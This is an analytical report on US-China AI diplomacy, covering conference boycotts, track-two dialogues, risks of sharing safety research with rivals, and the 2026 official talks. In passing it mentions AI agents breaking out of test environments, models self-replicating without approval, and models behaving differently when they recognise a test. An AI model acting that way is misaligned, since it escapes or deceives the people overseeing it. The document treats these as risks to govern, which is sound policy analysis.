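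CAST's rule was narrow, but some Chinese researchers behaved as if it were much broader. One scientist who had helped oversee reviewing at NeurIPS told The Wire China that many colleagues had decided not to submit because they feared a paper there would look "politically incorrect" and hurt their careers, although CAST had said nothing about careers in general. They were in much the same position as the American professor who avoids Chinese colleagues even though his work is public. A researcher at a Chinese university found it hard to decide whether to submit because his co-authors worked in different places and had different constraints.

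It is unclear how many stayed away from the December 2026 meeting, because no count of authors by country seems to be available yet. By 2025, China had overtaken the United States in papers presented at NeurIPS. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview*, a tally of authors' affiliations, lists 859 entries for Tsinghua University and 550 for Google. Measuring the boycott's effect will require the same figures for 2026.

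Chinese scientists are still taking part in the conference. Its organising committee includes members from Peking University and the Chinese company Ant Group. Tie-Yan Liu, head of the Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing, has an invited talk in Sydney. According to 网易's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026), he is the first serving scholar from a mainland Chinese university or research institute to be given one at the main venue. 网易's *刚刚，NeurIPS 2026最佳论文出炉！* (2026) reports that one of the runners-up for best paper is joint work between the Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data and the University of Southern California. But these are prominent individuals, and a boycott would be more likely to deter a junior researcher who needs CAST's money to travel.

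Earlier in 2026 the China Computer Federation downgraded the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) from its top rank to the second. Chinese researchers still submitted more than 4,000 papers, over 60% of the total, and the conference accepted 541 of them. 雷峰网's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局* concludes that the federation's rankings may influence authors less than people assume. However, a downgrade is a milder signal than a call to boycott, and it doesn't imply that submitting would be disloyal.

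IJCAI took place in Bremen in August 2026, and 669 people registered from China, more than from any other country. The reporter from 雷峰网 saw far fewer Chinese participants than that in the halls. Bo An, a senior member of the programme committee, attributed much of the gap to strict visa officers in Guangzhou, who had refused many applicants. These were German visas, so American rules cannot explain the refusals. Nobody has published the number of refusals, and the account rests on one organiser and one journalist. Still, it suggests that researchers who meet in a third country to avoid American visa problems may face visa refusals there too.

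Authors' absence from conferences matters more for diplomacy than for science, because their papers still circulate but they don't get to know the other scientists there. The NeurIPS dispute also gave Chinese institutions a reason to build alternatives. In the weeks after it, CAST and other national bodies asked the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how to make them more competitive, according to a scientist involved in one of the conferences. If those conferences do become more competitive, Chinese researchers will have less need to attend the ones where they now meet Americans.

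### Which safety topics rivals can share

Fear of investigators is only one reason for caution. A scientist may also worry that a conversation about safety will help a rival build something dangerous, and the usual checks give little guidance on this. They tell academics to look into a partner's military links, consult sanctions lists and see whether an item is subject to export controls. Bucknall and colleagues point out that few of these checks deal with the features of a particular technology, and they propose four risks to consider before rivals cooperate on AI safety:

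- The work could advance the most capable AI systems everywhere, because much safety research is dual-use.
- It could help the rival more than it helps one's own side.
- It could expose other secrets, such as weak points in a power grid that researchers have to describe in order to study cyberattacks on it.
- It could give a hostile partner the chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a back door in shared software.

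Bucknall and colleagues then apply these risks to four areas of research and judge verification to be one of the two safer ones. Verification means checking a claim that somebody has already made about an AI system, such as how much computing power a company used to train it. Confirming a known claim reveals little that is new and seldom makes a model more capable. The Open Skies Treaty worked on this principle by letting members fly over one another's territory only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. But an inspector in a data centre may learn about its security systems, and a partner who helps to write the checking software could build in a way to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

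The other safer area is protocols (written procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident). They mostly record what both sides already know, so there is little to leak. The larger danger is political, because governments and companies often try to write standards that favour themselves.

Infrastructure and evaluations are harder to share. A computing cluster built for safety experiments can also train a dangerous model. A good evaluation has to draw out a model's full abilities, and the techniques for this can improve a rival's system. An early example was telling a model to "think step by step", which raised scores on many tasks. Some work in both areas still carries little risk, such as general software for running tests and research on whether test results are reliable.

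These ratings are specialists' reasoned opinions and don't draw on any measurement of what past cooperation leaked. Two of the specialists also have a stake in the answer because they work for the Safe AI Forum, which organises dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists. The ratings assess risks without weighing benefits, and the safest topics tend to be safe because they pass on hardly anything new, which may also limit what they achieve. Verification is the more promising of the two because governments could not rely on an agreement about AI without it.

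Sharing a safety technology with an enemy has worked before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues note that early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons. Many AI safety methods are harder to separate from the system they protect.

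*Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, describes two ways track-two talks could do harm. One is proliferation, the spread of knowledge about how to build AI systems with stronger offensive or dual-use capabilities. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people rate a model's answers, is the paper's example because it makes a model more useful as well as safer.

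The other harm is unintended capabilities disclosure, in which a rival learns how advanced a country's systems are against its government's wishes. A participant might reveal this deliberately to build trust, or accidentally while describing a laboratory's work. The rival could then target weaknesses, or act more boldly because it knows what it faces. It is less clear whether disclosure would also speed up a race to build more powerful AI. Guest and Williams cite one formal model in which disclosure makes a race more dangerous, and a later one in which it does so only if a small lead greatly improves the chance of finishing first.

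Suppose an American and a Chinese delegation want to agree on what counts as a serious AI incident. They might decide to include any case where an AI agent breaks out of its test environment, and to require the developer to report it within three days. They can agree on this without describing any model, because the terms cover only what happened and who must be told.

Suppose the American and Chinese delegations want to compare tests of whether a model can break into a power station's control software. To show that a test is realistic, the Americans would have to describe real weaknesses in such software. To show that their score is the most the model can achieve, they would have to explain the prompts and tools that produced it, which the Chinese side could use on its own models. Sharing the score would itself disclose a capability. The delegations could still agree on what a report of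 such a test should contain without sharing the test.

The usual reply to these worries is that most academic AI work is already public. Anyone in Beijing can read an American paper on the day it appears, and American engineers study the models that DeepSeek and Alibaba release. Delip Rao, an AI researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Wire China that Chinese innovations have changed practice across the industry. A professor who refuses to explain a published method to a Chinese audience therefore protects almost nothing.

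The risk of a leak is greater for people who work at the companies that build the most capable models, because much of what they know is unpublished, such as which experiments failed and what the next model can do. That knowledge would be most useful in a dialogue on the risks of advanced AI, so the organizers have good reason to invite them but also the strongest reason to choose topics carefully. For university scientists discussing published research, the risk of a leak is small, and fear of an investigation is more likely to hold them back.

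## What the record of unofficial dialogues shows about their influence

A dialogue that leaks nothing may still have no effect on policy. In theory, experts in track-two talks test an idea in private until they know which version the other side could accept. They then report it to officials at home, who adopt, ignore or disown it.

The theory assumes that officials are short of time. R. David Edelman, a former White House official, takes part in a dialogue run by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), he says that people in government can't spend 100 hours in a dialogue or write a 50-page study of every issue, so they rely on outsiders for ideas.

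If a government later does what a dialogue proposed, that is weak evidence of influence, because officials may have had the idea already or got it from their own staff, a company or an ally. The evidence is stronger if the government did not hold the position before, if the dialogue's wording reappears in the official text, or if an official who did not take part says the idea came from the dialogue.

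### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy held 14 rounds of dialogue on AI and national security between October 2019 and June 2026, continuing through a pandemic and two changes of American president. Shortly before the official talks of May 2024, the American team reported in Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* that experts from both countries had agreed that weapons using AI should comply with international law and operate under appropriate human oversight. They had also agreed that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

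In August 2024, the two teams published a shared glossary. It compared definitions that each government's agencies had already published, rather than proposing common ones, and began with six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems". The Pentagon uses this term for any weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, China reserved it for weapons that, among other things, nobody can stop after launch. If the two governments banned "autonomous weapons" without noticing this difference, China's promise would cover almost no weapons.

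The best evidence that unofficial dialogues had influence is Biden and Xi's November 2024 agreement in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Experts in those dialogues had reached the same position at least half a year earlier.

The dialogue cannot have persuaded Washington, which had adopted the position in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. Britain and France had made the same commitment, and in May 2024 an American official publicly asked China and Russia to join them. So the dialogue could only have affected China's decision. Chinese officials may have found the commitment easier to accept because their own experts had already discussed it with Americans and did not consider it a trap. They may just as easily have responded to direct pressure from the Biden administration, or wanted a success to show from the last meeting with a departing president.

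The claim of influence comes largely from people who took part. Ryan Hass worked on China at the National Security Council under President Obama, but he is also a participant in the dialogue. He says on Brookings' podcast that he heard scepticism about track-two talks both in government and after leaving it. Biden's White House records, which might show whether a briefing from the dialogue reached the people who negotiated the Lima text, do not open to public requests until January 2030. Until then, it is reasonable to credit the dialogue with working out a position both governments could accept, but not with causing them to accept it.

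### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, organised by the Safe AI Forum, bring together scientists instead of security experts. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The first four meetings took place in England, Beijing, Venice and Shanghai between October 2023 and July 2025, and each ended with a public statement.

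The Beijing statement of March 2024 proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, or helping people build weapons of mass destruction. In Venice the scientists asked governments to prepare jointly for AI emergencies, and in Shanghai they called for red lines that outsiders could verify.

The Beijing statement may have influenced policy. Two months later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised to define the level of risk at which they would not develop or release a model. But Anthropic had published such a policy in September 2023, and the British and South Korean governments had organised the Seoul pledge. China's government had also said in October 2023 that AI must always remain under human control. The scientists gave these ideas a prominent joint endorsement, but they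 did not introduce them to either government.

### The Geneva talks of May 2024

The first official talks, in May 2024, were a test of what the unofficial dialogues had achieved. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had met nine times by then, and its American team had written that it worked discreetly partly to help the two governments gain confidence in dealing with each other directly.

The talks went badly and produced no joint statement. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the United States brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks of AI, whereas China sent foreign-policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. Washington said afterwards that it had raised China's misuse of AI, and Beijing said it had objected to American restrictions. Hass calls the meeting "shambolic" and blames poor diplomatic preparation,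 because the two sides arrived with different ideas of the agenda. Both accounts are American, and Chinese diplomats might not accept that they came unprepared.

Experts in unofficial dialogues had already covered many of the same issues. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams had discussed military AI for more than four years, and two months earlier Chinese scientists had signed the Beijing red lines, which addressed the risks that the Americans wanted to discuss. Either this work did not reach the Chinese delegation or, as seems more likely, it did not change the delegation's priorities. A government can learn from such dialogues what its rival wants to talk about, but they can't make it care more about extreme risks than about chips.

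### Chips for safety

China's aim in Geneva suggests a possible bargain that Singer calls "chips for safety". The United States would ease its controls on advanced AI chips, and in return China would commit to stronger safety measures, such as testing models for dangerous abilities before release.

Singer, who runs track-two dialogues himself, says Washington should reject such a deal in 2026, as it did in 2024. He gives almost no reasons, but there are good ones. The United States could not take back chips it had delivered, whereas China could drop its safety measures later, perhaps without anyone noticing. The extra chips would also help Chinese companies train the more capable models that the safety measures are meant to address. And China has its own reasons to stop terrorists from using its models to make a pathogen, so Washington might be trading chips for something it would get anyway.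 Singer notes that China has begun to invest more in safety without such a deal. The Shanghai AI Lab, for instance, has developed its own tests for extreme risks.

The argument for offering chips is that China has little reason to open its laboratories to inspection unless it gets something it wants, but chips may be a weaker incentive now than in 2024. The United States already allows some sales of Nvidia's H200 without asking Beijing for any safety commitment. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China had ordered few of them because it was trying to build its own chips (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If he is right, offering H200s would not persuade China to accept much, and offering better chips would meet more resistance in Washington.

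### What former officials expect from talks

People who have negotiated with China expect less from AI talks than people who work on AI safety do. In 2026 Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat and a fellow at the research organisation GovAI, polled seven former US officials who had taken part in official talks with China and six people involved in track-two work on AI safety. Both groups rated twelve possible topics for government talks from 1 to 5 on how much cooperation would reduce serious risks and on how likely meaningful progress was.

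Both groups mostly thought cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials rated only two topics above 50% feasibility: nuclear risk, and the use of new AI models to find and repair weaknesses in open-source software. The track-two group was more optimistic about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent. The topics with the highest combined ratings for feasibility and value were chemical, biological and similar threats from AI models, biosecurity controls on models, risks from non-state actors, and nuclear risk.

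The poll included only seven officials, so if one had changed a rating from 1 to 5, the average would have risen by almost 0.6 points. Kimmel found the participants through professional contacts and referrals. All were American, so the poll doesn't show what Chinese negotiators think is possible. The officials may have rated nuclear risk highly because Biden and Xi had already reached an agreement on it.

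The gap between the groups is still plausible, because the officials had seen talks fail for reasons unrelated to the subject being discussed. Kimmel recalls that China suspended military and climate talks after then House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022. Such crises disrupt track-two experts less because they can keep meeting after officials stop. This may make them too optimistic about what officials can do.

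### Access to decisions

One criticism of unofficial, or track two, dialogues is that participants have no say in decisions. Edelman concedes this and says track two can't claim better access than official, track one talks. He thinks it is valuable because it lets experts explore ideas while governments keep "total deniability".

Deniability is a good defence of the format, but it makes influence hard to prove. If it works, a government that takes up an idea has no reason to say where it came from, so the public record would look the same as if every official had ignored the dialogue. Funders could ask participants to keep a confidential log of whom they briefed and when, which historians or evaluators could later compare with official papers.

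Chinese participants also have limited freedom to depart from state positions. Fu Ying, who helped found the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, is a former vice foreign minister, and Beijing has a say in who attends meetings abroad because it approves their travel. This closeness to the government is useful in one respect, because whatever Chinese experts accept in private is probably something their government could accept too. A former vice minister can also take a message to people whom an American professor could not reach.

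Chinese experts do not simply repeat their diplomats' priorities. The scientists who signed the Beijing red lines were willing to discuss extreme risks, whereas the Chinese delegation in Geneva preferred to discuss export controls. But the red lines were compatible with what the Chinese government had said about human control, so they do not show that a Chinese scientist could openly oppose it.

### Delay and legitimacy

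Some American critics think China gains from talks even if they achieve nothing. As Kimmel describes their argument, Chinese negotiators have an incentive to give up very little, and long negotiations delay changes that Beijing does not want. He adds that this applies to both governments. Either may want to look like a responsible power, add an item to a thin summit statement, or stall binding rules.

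Delay does harm only if talks take the place of something better, and there is little sign that they have. No binding AI agreement between the two countries was close when the official talks resumed. Negotiations also did not stop the United States from acting on its own, as it tightened its limits on remote access to chips in the same week that Trump and Xi met in November 2026.

The concern about legitimacy has more support. In October 2026 Foreign Minister Wang Yi discussed AI with John Thornton, co-chair of the Asia Society's board of trustees, and the *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman, who had come to China for a forum on global governance. *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026), published by the state news agency Xinhua, reported that the visitors had congratulated Xi on a successful trip to the United States, and included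 Wang's claim that Xi's Global Governance Initiative had won wide international support. The meeting gave the two Americans access to a senior official and China's government favourable publicity. It isn't known whether anything they said affected policy. A closed meeting without a press report carries less risk of providing such publicity, which is a reason to prefer the more discreet Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue.

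The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, is also concerned that talks will gradually come to constrain only one side. An American company might slow down to honour a shared standard while a Chinese competitor ignored it. There is a precedent for broken promises. In 2015 Xi and Obama agreed that neither government would support hacking to steal trade secrets, a deal Kimmel calls short-lived and unenforceable. He proposes starting with exchanges of information, which restrict nobody. The nuclear agreement did not constrain the United States unfairly either, since it matched existing American policy. The criticism would be much stronger against a promise to limit the training of new models, unless inspectors could check that China was keeping it.

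Chinese critics have the opposite fear. According to Kimmel, a recent opinion article in China's state media accused the United States of conflating AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. Some American statements encourage this suspicion. Bessent said in November that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead, which implies that China's progress is a safety problem. Kimmel warns that Beijing may see even well-meant proposals, such as a joint pause in training, as a covert way to contain China.

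His remedy is to leave export controls to the economic talks and limit the safety talks to risks that threaten both countries. But in 2026 the two governments began their official AI dialogue within the economic talks.

### The official talks of 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume government talks on AI. *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026) reports that the first took place in September in New York, where Bessent, US trade representative Jamieson Greer and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng were preparing for a summit. China's Commerce Ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

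At the summit in Washington later that week, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which are almost identical except for the name of the technology. The White House called it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and said the two sides had agreed to use that term, but the Chinese government still called it AI. The White House also said the next exchange would occur "by" November, while China said "in" November.

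The larger gap is that the channel's purpose is unclear. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report. EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. An agreed channel can also go unused. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the American defence secretary tried to call his counterpart on a line built for such crises, but the Chinese military did not connect the call.

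Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). These positions are compatible, since two governments can warn each other of accidents without accepting global rules. But the positions leave little room for the binding red lines that scientists have proposed.

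The next day Bessent announced a more specific result, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved. Xinhua's report of the meeting mentions human control of AI in general but no military agreement. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither side has explained how the agreement will work. China may have made a real commitment and chosen not to publicise it, or Bessent may have presented a general remark as a promise.

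It is unclear whether the AI talks due in November took place. As of 17 November, officials still expected them, and there seems to be no later public report that they happened or were cancelled. Before the leaders met in Shenzhen, Bessent said the meeting would advance the new dialogue, so the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the November exchange.

Unofficial experts tried to shape the talks. At a Brookings event in October, Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested that the governments start by sharing limited information about incidents, some of it already public. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, another Washington think tank, wanted exchanges on how to test models that behave differently when they recognise a test. Both hoped for a regular dialogue and a way to communicate about cross-border incidents, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*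 (2026). Trump and Xi had already agreed to both in principle in September, so on these points the experts were elaborating on the leaders' decision. Chan stressed that Chinese engagement depends on a "green light from the top".

Singer's proposal is more likely to have had influence because it came earlier. In May he urged the governments to begin by sharing good practice in testing models for extreme risks. In November Bessent said that the new dialogue would include an exchange of testing methods, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. No official has said that the idea came from Singer or from any track-two meeting, and the Treasury had its own reason to want the exchange. According to Singer's article, Bessent had already warned that AI could help attackers strike American banks on a large scale.

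The Treasury's role also made it harder for the established dialogues to have influence. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams are national-security specialists, whose natural contacts are in defence and foreign-policy departments, but in 2026 the US Treasury secretary, the US trade representative and the Chinese vice premier responsible for the economy did much of the negotiating.
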